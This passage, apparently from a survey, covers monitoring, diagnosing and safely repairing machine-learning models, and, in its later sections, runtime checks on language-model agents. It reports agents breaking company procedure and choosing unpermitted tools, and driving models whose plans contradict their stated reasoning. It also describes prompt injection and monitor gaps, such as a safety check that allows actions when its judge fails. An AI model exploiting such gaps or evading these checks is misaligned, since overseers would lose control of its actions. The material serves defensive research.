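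Existing methods usually assume that the data changed for one reason. Importance weighting assumes that the population changed. Optimal transport, as used here, pairs each new record with an old labelled one and keeps the old label, so it assumes that only the recorded features changed. Leest and colleagues simulated both kinds of change and measured how far each method's estimate was from the true F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

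| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed match with listening history | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well for the cause it assumes, but does worse than reporting the old score when the other cause is present or both are.

Counterfactual model testing handles data faults and population changes separately. Suppose customers' ages are missing from 60% of the new records and the pipeline fills the gaps with 33. The engineers replace the age with 33 in a random 60% of the old records. They then use importance weighting to match the old records to the new population, based only on features that the fault did not affect, such as country. Finally, they run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known labels.

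They can also repeat the test without the fault. The difference between the two results estimates how much repairing the pipeline would improve the model's performance.

In tests on twelve datasets with missing values, this reduced the average error in the estimated F1 score to 2.6 points, from 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. For customer cancellations, the error was 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 and 11.2. But on loan defaults with missing values, the new method did worse than assuming no change, with an error of 3.4 points compared with 2.9.

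The method assumes that engineers have identified each fault and recorded enough to reproduce it. In a test with four simultaneous faults, the estimates became less accurate as fewer of the faults were known. The method also assumes that records with the same values for the unaffected features have the same distribution of other features and labels as before. For example, if customers of a given age and country lose interest in the service, weighting by age and country won't reproduce the change. Leest and colleagues simulated all the faults, so they have not shown that engineers can recognise and record real ones well enough.

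They also followed the cancellation model through twelve weeks of data with five simulated faults. In week 6, a failure to retrieve customer profiles affected many records, but repairing it would hardly have improved the model. A change in how the pipeline recorded payment methods did more damage, and the method correctly ranked it as the most valuable repair.

In week 8 the model's performance fell sharply, and the method did not detect it. The drop was already in the original data, before the researchers added any faults, and the cancellation rate nearly doubled at the same time. The researchers did not establish the cause. Labels for this model take 37 days to arrive, so a company relying on the estimate would have learned of the failure more than a month later.

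## How does a flagged error lead to a repaired model?

After an error is flagged, the system has to stay safe while engineers look for the cause and work on a repair. Suppose a driverless shuttle passes a parked car covered in snow. Its camera detector finds the car, loses it for one frame and finds it again, and a flicker check flags the error.

### Keeping the system safe

The shuttle can't wait for a diagnosis. One option is to give control to simpler software whose safety engineers have already verified, an arrangement called the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three components:

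- The high-performance controller normally runs the system. It may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify.
- The high-assurance controller keeps the system stable and safe, possibly at the cost of performance.
- The decision module switches to the high-assurance controller if the other controller's actions may be unsafe. It can switch back once the system is safe and stable.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't have to do everything the main controller does. A shuttle's backup might only slow the vehicle to a stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

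Some good backups are too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

These guarantees depend on the decision module's information about the surroundings. If the detector has stopped detecting the snow-covered car, the module may calculate that the road is clear and leave the main controller in charge. A flicker check could alert the module that the detector is unreliable, but the module would also receive the check's false alarms.

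A false alarm does less harm if the system can return to normal afterwards. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional design, in which the backup stays in control forever once it takes over. If a check raises one false alarm per 100,000 frames at 30 frames a second, or about one an hour, the shuttle would spend most of a working day in its backup mode. The paper's own design can return control to the neural network and retrain it during operation. If the shuttle returned to normal after ten seconds, the same check would make it drive slowly for about ten seconds an hour, with some risk of being hit from behind.

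A model that only advises people can abstain, meaning it gives no answer. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) sets the threshold for abstaining by how many correct answers it would withhold on separate test data. Suppose a hospital tests an X-ray classifier on 1,000 labelled images and it is right on 900. A threshold that withholds every output with a severity score of 1 or more would withhold 60 wrong outputs and 45 correct ones (5% of the correct outputs). A threshold of 2 would withhold 30 wrong outputs and 9 correct ones (1%). If the hospital is willing to lose at most 2% of the correct outputs, it has to choose the second threshold, and 70 wrong outputs still reach the doctors.

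A false alarm then means a radiologist spends time reading an image without the model's help. Abstention alone does not help the shuttle, which keeps moving when its detector produces no output.

The system can also hand the decision to a person. If one remote assistant supervises 20 shuttles, and each has one false alarm an hour that takes 30 seconds to dismiss, the assistant spends ten minutes of every hour dismissing them. Two shuttles may also need help at once. Handover works best when the person has time to think. In Tempe, even an attentive operator would have had only two to four seconds to respond. The person can be wrong too, as Waymo's remote assistant was about the school bus in Austin.

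### Finding what the errors have in common

A single car that the model detects in some video frames but misses in others gives engineers little evidence about the cause. If nobody has labeled the images for possible causes, such as snow, engineers can use slice discovery, in which an algorithm groups similar-looking images on which the model makes the same kind of error.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a widely studied method with three steps:

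1. Domino computes an embedding of each image with a network such as CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions. A photo and a phrase that describes it have similar embeddings.
2. It sorts the images into slices by their embeddings, their true labels and the model's predictions.
3. It averages the embeddings in a slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class and looks for the phrase closest to the result. For a slice of snow-covered cars, subtracting the average for "car" might leave something close to "snow".

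The second step uses a mixture model, which treats the data as if each slice had produced its own cloud of embeddings and its own mix of labels and predictions. Write z for the embedding, y for the true label and ŷ for the prediction. The likelihood of an image is the sum, over all slices S, of

P(S) × P(z | S) × P(y | S)^γ × P(ŷ | S)^γ.

Domino adjusts the slices to make the whole dataset as likely as possible. A larger γ gives more weight to the type of error and less to how similar the images look.

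Domino needs the labels, y in the formula, to distinguish a missed car from an empty street where the model correctly detected no car. If engineers used an assertion's flags instead, the slices would leave out every error the assertion misses. Someone therefore has to label a sample that includes unflagged images.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset and a model with known weak slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Some slices are caused by a misleading correlation, such as the one between collapsed lungs and chest drains. On slices of this kind in photographs, Domino did worse than a method that only sorts images by label and prediction.

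The researchers had created these weak slices on purpose, for example by making one type of image rare in training. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) checked the public part of this benchmark and found that some models did better on a supposedly weak slice than overall. Many slice methods also suit object detectors poorly, according to *VISLIX* (2025), because they use the whole image, whereas a detector's errors depend on one object and its immediate surroundings.

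### Do people draw the right conclusion from a slice?

An engineer still has to look at the slice and work out what is wrong. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this. The researchers trained a network to recognise objects in photographs and produced slices for five types of object, including trains and broccoli. Some slices came from Domino, some from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the network's errors.

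Fifteen computer science students each examined 20 images from each of 12 slices. For each slice, they described the group of images on which they thought the network did badly. The researchers then looked for other images that fitted each description, and found enough to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general.

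| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Standard error | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, but more than a quarter of the conclusions people drew from its slices were wrong. The difference between PlaneSpot and random errors could be due to chance.

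Descriptions were no more reliable when a slice looked convincing. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two algorithms. The three students who examined each slice also often disagreed. They all gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices, and gave three different descriptions for 30%.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms mislead people because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of all cars and 30 of the 100 cars in snow. An algorithm might put 18 of those 30 misses in a slice with only two of the cars in snow that the model found. An engineer who sees 18 errors in 20 snowy pictures will probably blame the snow, although snow makes no difference to the model's error rate.

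The remedy is to test the description on images chosen regardless of whether the model was right about them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool for this, SemSlicer, which is meant to find every example that fits a description.

A user study in *VLSlice* (2023) also found misplaced confidence. Participants who explored a model with a simple sorted list were confident in their slices, but many labelled a slice "formal wear" when it contained only masculine-looking people in suits. A newer method, *CB-SLICE* (2026), was scored on how well its slices matched known error slices, which doesn't show whether people would describe the problem correctly.

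### Can explanations reveal the bug?

Engineers can also use explanation methods, which try to show what a model's output depends on. These could help when a model relies on a spurious cue, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. A spurious cue accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted spurious cues in images. They added a hospital tag to every image from before puberty in a set of hand X-rays used to estimate the age of a child's bones. They also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

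To confirm that a model had learned a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had placed in other classes. They called the model defective if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class linked to the cue. They called a model normal only if fewer than 10% switched, for every cue and class.

They then tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution produces a map of the pixels that most affect the output.
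- Concept activation measures how far the output depends on a concept the user has defined, such as stripes.
- Training point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

The attribution maps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and examined images that contained it. On the hand X-rays, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps from normal models, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer could easily conclude that a sound model was defective. Neither attribution nor concept activation reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

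An engineer who doesn't know about a cue may only look at images without it. The researchers concluded that none of the methods could reliably expose a defective model in this case, but their attribution results are less clear-cut. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four attribution methods gave noticeably different maps for normal and defective models, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39. However, an engineer normally has just one model and wouldn't know what the normal map should look like.

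Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Defective model, not told | Defective model, told |
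|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made people who hadn't been told about the cues somewhat more doubtful about the defective model, but their median rating fell only to the middle of the scale. People rejected the model only when they knew about the cues and could use concept activation to test for them.

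*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare explanation methods when the cue is unknown, and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some of them may work. For now, explanations seem better suited to checking a suspected cue than to finding an unknown one. The test that Adebayo and colleagues used to identify defective models may be more useful to engineers. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can add the tag to a few hundred images and count how many predictions change.

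### Choosing which flagged cases to label

Once engineers have a likely cause, they need training data that corrects it. Assertions can flag far more cases than people can label, and several assertions may flag the same case. Kang and colleagues developed an algorithm called BAL to select which flagged cases people should label next, an approach known as active learning.

The problem resembles a gambler's choice between slot machines with unknown payouts, which mathematicians call a multi-armed bandit. The gambler has to try each machine often enough to learn which ones pay, but also wants to play the best one. For BAL, a payout is an improvement in the model. Measuring the improvement from every single label would require retraining the model each time, so BAL uses the number of flags instead:

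1. In the first round, it picks cases at random from those each assertion flagged. People label them, and developers retrain the model.
2. It runs the assertions again and calculates how far the number of flags from each one fell.
3. For most of the next round, it picks an assertion with a probability proportional to that fall. It then picks one of the cases the assertion flagged, favouring those with a high severity score.
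4. It spends 25% of the labels on cases picked at random across the assertions, so that none is neglected.
5. If no assertion's flags fell by at least 1%, it switches to random sampling or to uncertainty sampling (least confident outputs first).

Suppose people can label 100 frames in the next round. BAL would pick 25 of them at random across the three assertions and divide the other 75, on average, as follows.

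| Assertion | Flags before | Flags after | Fall | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker | 1,000 | 800 | 20% | 50 |
| Appear | 500 | 450 | 10% | 25 |
| Multibox | 200 | 200 | 0% | 0 |

BAL puts most of the labels where earlier labels seem to have helped. This is efficient if flicker errors are still decreasing, but multibox errors may need more labels before they decrease at all, and until then they depend on the 25% of labels that BAL assigns at random.

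Kang and colleagues tested BAL on night-time traffic video, labelling 100 frames in each of five rounds and using a test set from a different day. BAL reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 62% with 40% fewer labels than random or uncertainty sampling, which saved at most 200 of the 500 labels. After the fifth round, BAL scored 1.5 points higher than the other two methods, close to the 1.7 points that detectors gained on a standard benchmark from doubling the depth of the network.

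However, the researchers ran each trial on the traffic video only twice because labels were expensive. Two runs are too few to show how much the result varies by chance, so the 40% is rough. BAL also did better than both alternatives on the NuScenes driving data, where each trial ran eight times. For the heart recordings, the researchers had only one assertion, so there were no others to choose from. Choosing from the data it flagged did better than random sampling and about as well as uncertainty sampling, averaged over eight runs.

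### Training without new human labels

Developers can also retrain the model on the corrections that assertions propose. For example, if the model detects a car in a video, misses it briefly and then detects it again, an assertion can propose a box for the car in the frames where it was missed. Kang and colleagues tried training on these proposed corrections, called weak labels, in three fields.

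| Data | Score | Original model | After weak labels | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic video | mAP | 34.4 | 49.9 | 45% |
| NuScenes driving data | mAP | 10.6 | 14.1 | 33% |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | Accuracy | 70.7% | 72.1% | 2% |

The traffic video experiment used 750 frames that the flicker check had flagged and 250 random ones. The paper reports a gain of 46%, but its published scores give 45%, perhaps because the scores were rounded afterwards.

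The video gain is large for a method that needs no new human labels, but the detector had learned from still photographs, so it had a lot to gain from any training on video. The experiment compared the retrained detector only with the original, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the corrections and how much from further training on the same street. The detectors in the BAL experiment did better, reaching 62% with a few hundred human labels.

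On the driving data, the weak labels came from the lidar detector, and the camera detector learned to reproduce its boxes. Any car the lidar detector missed would also be missing from these labels. The camera detector improved but remained poor. On the heart recordings, the improvement was about 14 fewer errors per 1,000.

### Fewer alarms without fewer errors

A model does not always become more accurate when assertions fire less often, although BAL assumes that it does. A detector will stop flickering whether it learns to detect faint cars in every frame or in none. Weak labels can teach it to ignore them, because one possible correction for a car that appears only briefly is to delete its box, which makes the label wrong if the car was real.

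To guard against this, people can check random frames that no assertion flagged, before and after retraining. Suppose 90% of flagged frames contain a real error, and people check 1,000 unflagged frames for each version of the model.

| | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged frames out of 10,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Errors in flagged frames | 180 | 45 |
| Errors found in 1,000 unflagged frames | 30 | 45 |
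| Estimated errors in all unflagged frames | 294 | 448 |
| Estimated total | 474 | 493 |

Flags fell by 75%, but the estimated number of errors rose slightly. The rise could be chance, but if errors had fallen as much as flags, people would have found only about 7 errors in the second sample. The sample therefore clearly shows that the flags are misleading. The frames must be new to the model. The team can also keep one assertion out of the repair and use it only for testing.

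### New errors after retraining

A retrained model can also fail where the old one was right. Researchers call this a negative flip. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measure it with the negative flip rate:

NFR = (number of test cases the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong) / (number of test cases).

A positive flip is a case that only the new model gets right, and a negative flip is one that only the old model gets right. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so accuracy can improve even when the new model makes many new errors.

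Yan and colleagues compared two networks of the same design, trained on the same ImageNet photographs from different random starts. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those are negative flips, which are images the old network got right and the new one gets wrong, replacing one network with the other leaves accuracy unchanged but gives users new errors on 5.2% of images. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) suggests dividing this rate by the new model's error rate. Here that gives 5.2/21.7, so the old network was right on about 24% of the images the new network gets wrong.

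Published rates aren't always comparable. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the number of cases the old model got right instead of by all cases, which would turn 5.2% into 6.6%.

Adding labels doesn't necessarily reduce negative flips. In *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) followed models through repeated rounds of labelling and retraining. Accuracy rose on both of their main datasets of small photographs, but while the negative flip rate fell on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it rose on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. It also rose when some classes were rare in the training data. This is a concern for repairs based on assertions, because the flagged cases are unbalanced by design. *LADDER* (2024) also warns that repairs aimed at the worst group can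 increase errors in others, so a shuttle retrained on snow may do worse in rain.

Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, trains the new model to imitate the old one, mainly on examples the old one gets right. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss. For each example, the penalty is

(α + β × c) × D,

where D is the difference between the two models' outputs, c is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α and β are weights that the developer chooses. On ImageNet, this lowered the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate was almost the same (30.5% compared with 30.3%). Averaging the outputs of many networks lowered the rate further, to 1.70%, but took about 15 times as many parameters.

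Because some flips remain, the team needs to compare the two versions case by case. It can keep a fixed set of labelled cases that the old model gets right, divided into slices such as snow, rain and pedestrians close to the shuttle, then run the new model on all of them and examine every failure. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends treating a new failure as a reason to look more closely, because it doesn't prove a fault. The label may be wrong, for example. But if the new model does miss a pedestrian in front of the shuttle whom the old model detected, the team should not release it, however much its average has improved. Even if the team finds no flips in 1,000 independent cases, the rule of three still allows a rate of up to 0.3% on similar data.

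The fixed set can't include conditions nobody thought of, so the team can also run the new model silently beside the old one on live data. Benkert and colleagues use the fact that a flip is possible only where the two models' outputs differ. If they differ on 300 of 10,000 frames, people need to label only those 300 to find every flip. Suppose the new model alone is right on 180 of them, the old model alone is right on 100, and both are wrong on 20. Accuracy has risen by 0.8 percentage points, and the negative flip rate is 1%. Engineers can then look for what the 100 new errors have in common. They still need the random check of unflagged frames, because a car that both models miss produces no disagreement.

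## Do these methods work for language models and agents?

These methods work well for requirements that code can check, such as which tools a program may use and in what order. They are less reliable for requirements about meaning, because another language model usually checks these, and it can make the same mistake as the model it is checking.

A language model writes text in response to a request, called a prompt. An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and acts on its replies through tools, which are functions the program makes available to the model. An airline's agent might have one tool that looks up a reservation and another that cancels it.

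A program can check a car detector's boxes by comparing them with labels, but this works less well for text. There are hundreds of correct ways to tell a passenger that a refund takes five days, and a program that compared the text with one recorded answer would reject most of them. An agent also needs many steps to finish a task. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time.

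An agent's actions may also be at fault even when the final result looks right. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, examined recorded runs from τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents that scores only the final state of the database. Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the type of service. On every such task, it broke a company procedure in at least one attempt. Many of these violations were of a single rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks with four successes and no violations rises from zero to between 19% and 59%.

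The table sorts some requirements for an airline's agent by how developers can check them.

| Subject | Code can decide | Needs a judgement of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | It has the required fields | Its summary agrees with the booking |
| Tool | It is on the permitted list | It suits what the customer asked for |
| Refund | The amount is within the limit | The customer's reason is genuine |
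| Order of actions | The lookup comes before the cancellation | The customer understood the terms before agreeing |

### What programs check around a model call

In software, a contract states what must be true before a piece of code runs and what the code guarantees afterwards. A language model makes no such guarantees, so the program around it has to enforce the contract. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model. The agents included coding assistants, research tools and a trading program.

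Language-model agents read the code, and three of the researchers reviewed the results, making 17,428 judgements. The researchers found 5,017 constraints. Programs enforced 78% of these, mostly by testing a value. In 7.6% of cases the program made a violation impossible, for instance by not giving the model a tool.

The other 22%, about 1,100 constraints, existed only as requests in the prompt. If the model ignored one, the program would not detect it. Code can't check some requests, such as "reason carefully", but 268 of them concerned the form of the output, which code can always check. The agent TradingAgents, for example, prompts the model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

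Counting the checks in a program doesn't show which ones are missing, so Weng and colleagues had one agent describe the purpose of each call to the model and a second derive the necessary constraints from that description, without access to the code. A third agent extracted the constraints the code enforced, and a fourth compared the two lists. Programs fully met only 37% of the 2,699 expected constraints. The code checked something both before and after the model replied at 82% of the calls, but only 5.3% of calls met every expected constraint.

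The 5.3% figure is low partly because the measure is strict. The typical contract had four expected constraints, and if programs met each one independently 37% of the time, only about 2% would meet all four. The expected constraints are also a reconstruction, and other analysts might have chosen somewhat different ones.

Still, some of the gaps are plainly mistakes. The research tool STORM prompts a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and to reply with exactly "Yes." or with "No" and a reason. Its code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it accepts the topic if the reply starts with a lowercase "no". An optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, uses a model to judge whether an action complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program allows the action.

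Most gaps would do little harm. The researchers ruled out 83% of the 1,697 gaps because, for example, the bad value never reached anything important or a later check stopped it. For 114 gaps (7%), the missing constraint would have blocked or narrowed a path to a harmful action. These gaps came from 60 underlying faults, and the researchers triggered 38 of the faults in tests. Some faults needed no attacker. In all five runs of one test, the agent JARVIS chose a tool outside the list it had received.

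A code change stopped the original attack or error in all 38 cases, and in 23 of them no known variation worked afterwards. Most of the other 15 needed a judgement of meaning or stronger isolation from the rest of the computer. The trigger tests used one substitute model and at most ten phrasings of each attack, so they don't show how often the faults occur in normal use.

### Assertions from prompt histories

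*SPADE* (2024) describes an earlier attempt to turn requests in a prompt into checks. It uses the prompt's edit history as a rough list of errors that developers have already noticed, since they often edit a prompt after seeing a bad output. For example, if a developer adds "Use at most three sentences", earlier replies were probably too long.

SPADE compares successive versions of a prompt and uses a language model to write a Python function to check each new requirement. A function can count sentences, for example, or call a language model to assess something code can't check, such as tone. This produces too many functions, some redundant and some wrong. SPADE then uses outputs that people have marked as good or bad to select a small set of functions that catches enough of the bad outputs without rejecting too many good ones.

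In tests on nine real applications, SPADE selected 14% fewer assertions than simpler methods and produced 21% fewer false failures (good outputs that an assertion rejects). These figures are relative, so they don't show what precision a developer should expect. Like hand-written model assertions, SPADE's checks can't cover an error that no developer has noticed.

### Looking up a reservation before cancelling it

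SPADE checks one output at a time, but many rules for agents concern the order of several actions. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, present a system that enforces such rules while an agent runs. One rule requires the agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it:

∀ c₁: Cancel(x). ∃ c₂: LookUp(x′). c₂ ≺ c₁ and x = x′.

In words, every call c₁ that cancels a reservation x must come after a call c₂ that looks up the same reservation.

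SOTERIA works in four steps:

1. During setup, a language model translates the company's written policy into formulas. People check them and add any that are missing. The airline policy needed 24 formulas and a few hours of work.
2. For each task, a language model writes a plan in a small programming language. A program called Dafny tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the formulas. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the plan, up to eight times.
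3. Before the agent calls a tool, a monitor adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and evaluates every formula. If one would fail, the monitor blocks the call and tells the agent why. The agent can then use the plan to find another way forward.
4. After the call, the monitor checks the tool's result. If a cancellation tool returns a booking that is still active, the system stops, because its assumptions about the tool were wrong.

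He and colleagues trace a request to cancel reservation RES123. The policy requires the agent to confirm that none of the flights has departed and, in this simplified example, that the customer booked within the last 24 hours.

| Call the agent proposes | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Look up RES123 | Allowed |
| Cancel RES123 | Blocked, because the agent has not checked for departed flights |
| Check RES123 for departed flights | Allowed, and there are none |
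| Calculate the time since booking | Allowed, and the answer is 12 hours |
| Cancel RES123 | Allowed |

The lookup rule alone would have permitted the second call. If the agent had tried to cancel before the lookup, it would have broken that rule too. The trace comes from a strict mode that permits only the next step in the plan. In the normal mode, the agent can depart from the plan as long as it breaks no rules, so it could look up another booking for the customer.

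The researchers tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks with four language models. The table shows the results for the most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 50 airline tasks and 43 tasks with files and documents. The model judge is NeMo Guardrails, which uses a language model to review each proposed action.

| Tasks | Safeguard | Completed | Completed with no violation | All runs with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
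| Airline | None | 64% | 52% | 82% |
| Airline | Model judge | 70% | 54% | 82% |
| Airline | SOTERIA | 88% | 88% | 100% |
| Files | None | 30% | 12% | 56% |
| Files | Model judge | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| Files | SOTERIA | 19% | 19% | 100% |

On the airline tasks, SOTERIA improved both safety and completion. On the file tasks, the agent completed fewer tasks with SOTERIA than without a safeguard, but it completed more without a violation (eight compared with five).

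The design almost guarantees the 100% figure, because the monitor blocks violations of the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations. The figure shows that the enforcement works, but not that the formulas capture the whole policy. He and colleagues had to correct some formulas and add others while auditing the results. With verified plans but no monitor, two smaller models still committed 12 and 22 violations on the airline tasks.

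Plans are useful for rules about what must happen later, such as a rule that the agent must read a file back after writing it. A monitor that examines only the next call can't flag a missing read, since the agent might still read the file. Dafny can reject a plan in which some path ends without the read. Planning costs about $0.80 per airline task with Opus, compared with $0.32 for the agent alone.

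### How many violations do rules catch?

Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, checks tool calls without relying on a plan. It uses temporal logic, as some perception monitors do, and can also count, so it can enforce a limit of two transfers even when each transfer would be acceptable on its own.

The researchers tested it on 280 tasks from seven kinds of customer service. The company's procedure permitted some tasks and forbade others.

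| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Model judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The model judge blocked nearly every forbidden task but also stopped most of the permitted ones. Putting the procedure in the prompt worked better with this model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but with the weaker Flash-Lite it blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still blocked 98%, because its decisions don't depend on the model's ability to follow instructions.

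The same rules did less well in a larger test, catching 75% of 5,435 recorded runs in which agents built on 23 models had done something unsafe. Giving the monitor perfect information about whether the agent's main action had succeeded raised the detection rate by only 0.3 percentage points, so in nearly all the missed runs the agent broke requirements that no rule covered. The false alarm rate on safe runs was below 1% for 19 of the 23 models.

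Rules on tool calls also can't catch harm that involves no forbidden call. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Of the attacks ContrAgent missed in a test, 82% led to no malicious tool call, and some of these changed only what the agent wrote to the user. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call in which each value was legitimate on its own.

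### When the answers agree

To judge meaning without labels, developers can ask the model the same question several times. If its answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Semantic entropy measures the disagreement while ignoring differences in wording:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness.
2. A language model compares the answers in pairs. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
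3. The program calculates the share p of answers in each group and adds up −p ln p over the groups.

Suppose a passenger asks how long after booking she can cancel for a full refund. Of ten answers, five mean 24 hours, three mean 48 hours and two mean 72 hours. The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03.

If all ten answers mean 24 hours, the entropy is 0, even if one says "a day" and another "until this time tomorrow". Without grouping answers by meaning, ten different wordings would give an entropy of ln 10 = 2.30, and the model would appear very uncertain.

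Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested how well semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones. Its AUROC averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. The improvement is useful, but many wrong answers still have lower entropy than right ones.

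The method is meant to catch answers that change arbitrarily between attempts. If the airline's limit is 24 hours but the model has learned 48 hours, it may give 48 in all ten answers. The entropy is then 0 and the check misses the error, just as a flicker check misses a car that the detector never finds.

A model judge is a second language model that reads an output and scores it. It can catch an error that the first model repeats every time, but only if the judge doesn't make the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated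 errors even when they came from different companies.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A second model, acting as a judge, answers the same questions and approves any answer that matches its own. If the judge is also wrong on 50 of those 100 questions, and gives the same wrong answer as the first model on 60% of the 50, it approves 30 wrong answers. A third model trained on the same data may catch few of them. A small sample of human labels can correct the estimated error rate, as in prediction-powered monitoring, but it doesn't identify the wrong answers outside the sample that the judge approved.

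Judges can also share a mistake because they lack the same information. This happened in a study of a driving model.

### Does a driving model do what it says?

Some driving models write a short explanation before they plan a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, for example, might write that it will change lanes to the left because the traffic ahead is slow. It then produces a trajectory, the car's intended path over the next 6.4 seconds. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested whether a monitor could detect when the explanation and the trajectory don't match.

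The researchers collected 150 pairs of explanations and trajectories from a simulator that reconstructs real drives. An explanation can serve as a check only if it is sound, so people first judged whether each one fitted the scene, proposed a safe action and made sense. Only 100 explanations met all three criteria. Most of the others described something that wasn't there, such as a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. Explanations were sound in 61 of 75 cases of keeping to a lane, but in only 16 of 42 cases of changing lanes.

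Among the 100 sound explanations, 26 did not match the trajectory. In one case, the planned trajectory turned into the kerb instead of following the explanation. The researchers then had four models score each pair of explanation and trajectory from 1 to 5, counting a score of 1 or 2 as a mismatch. Each model received the explanation with either the car's raw positions and speeds, or the same data plus the car's position relative to its lane.

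The extra information matters when the road curves. In one pair, the explanation was to nudge left around a rubbish bin, and the car moved left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But the lane curved right, so the trajectory ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading and, on its own, seems to contradict the explanation.

Yu and colleagues measured each monitor by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

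F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best monitor flagged 25 pairs, of which 21 were real mismatches, and missed five other mismatches. Its precision was 0.84 (21/25), its recall was 0.81 (21/26) and its F1 score was 0.82.

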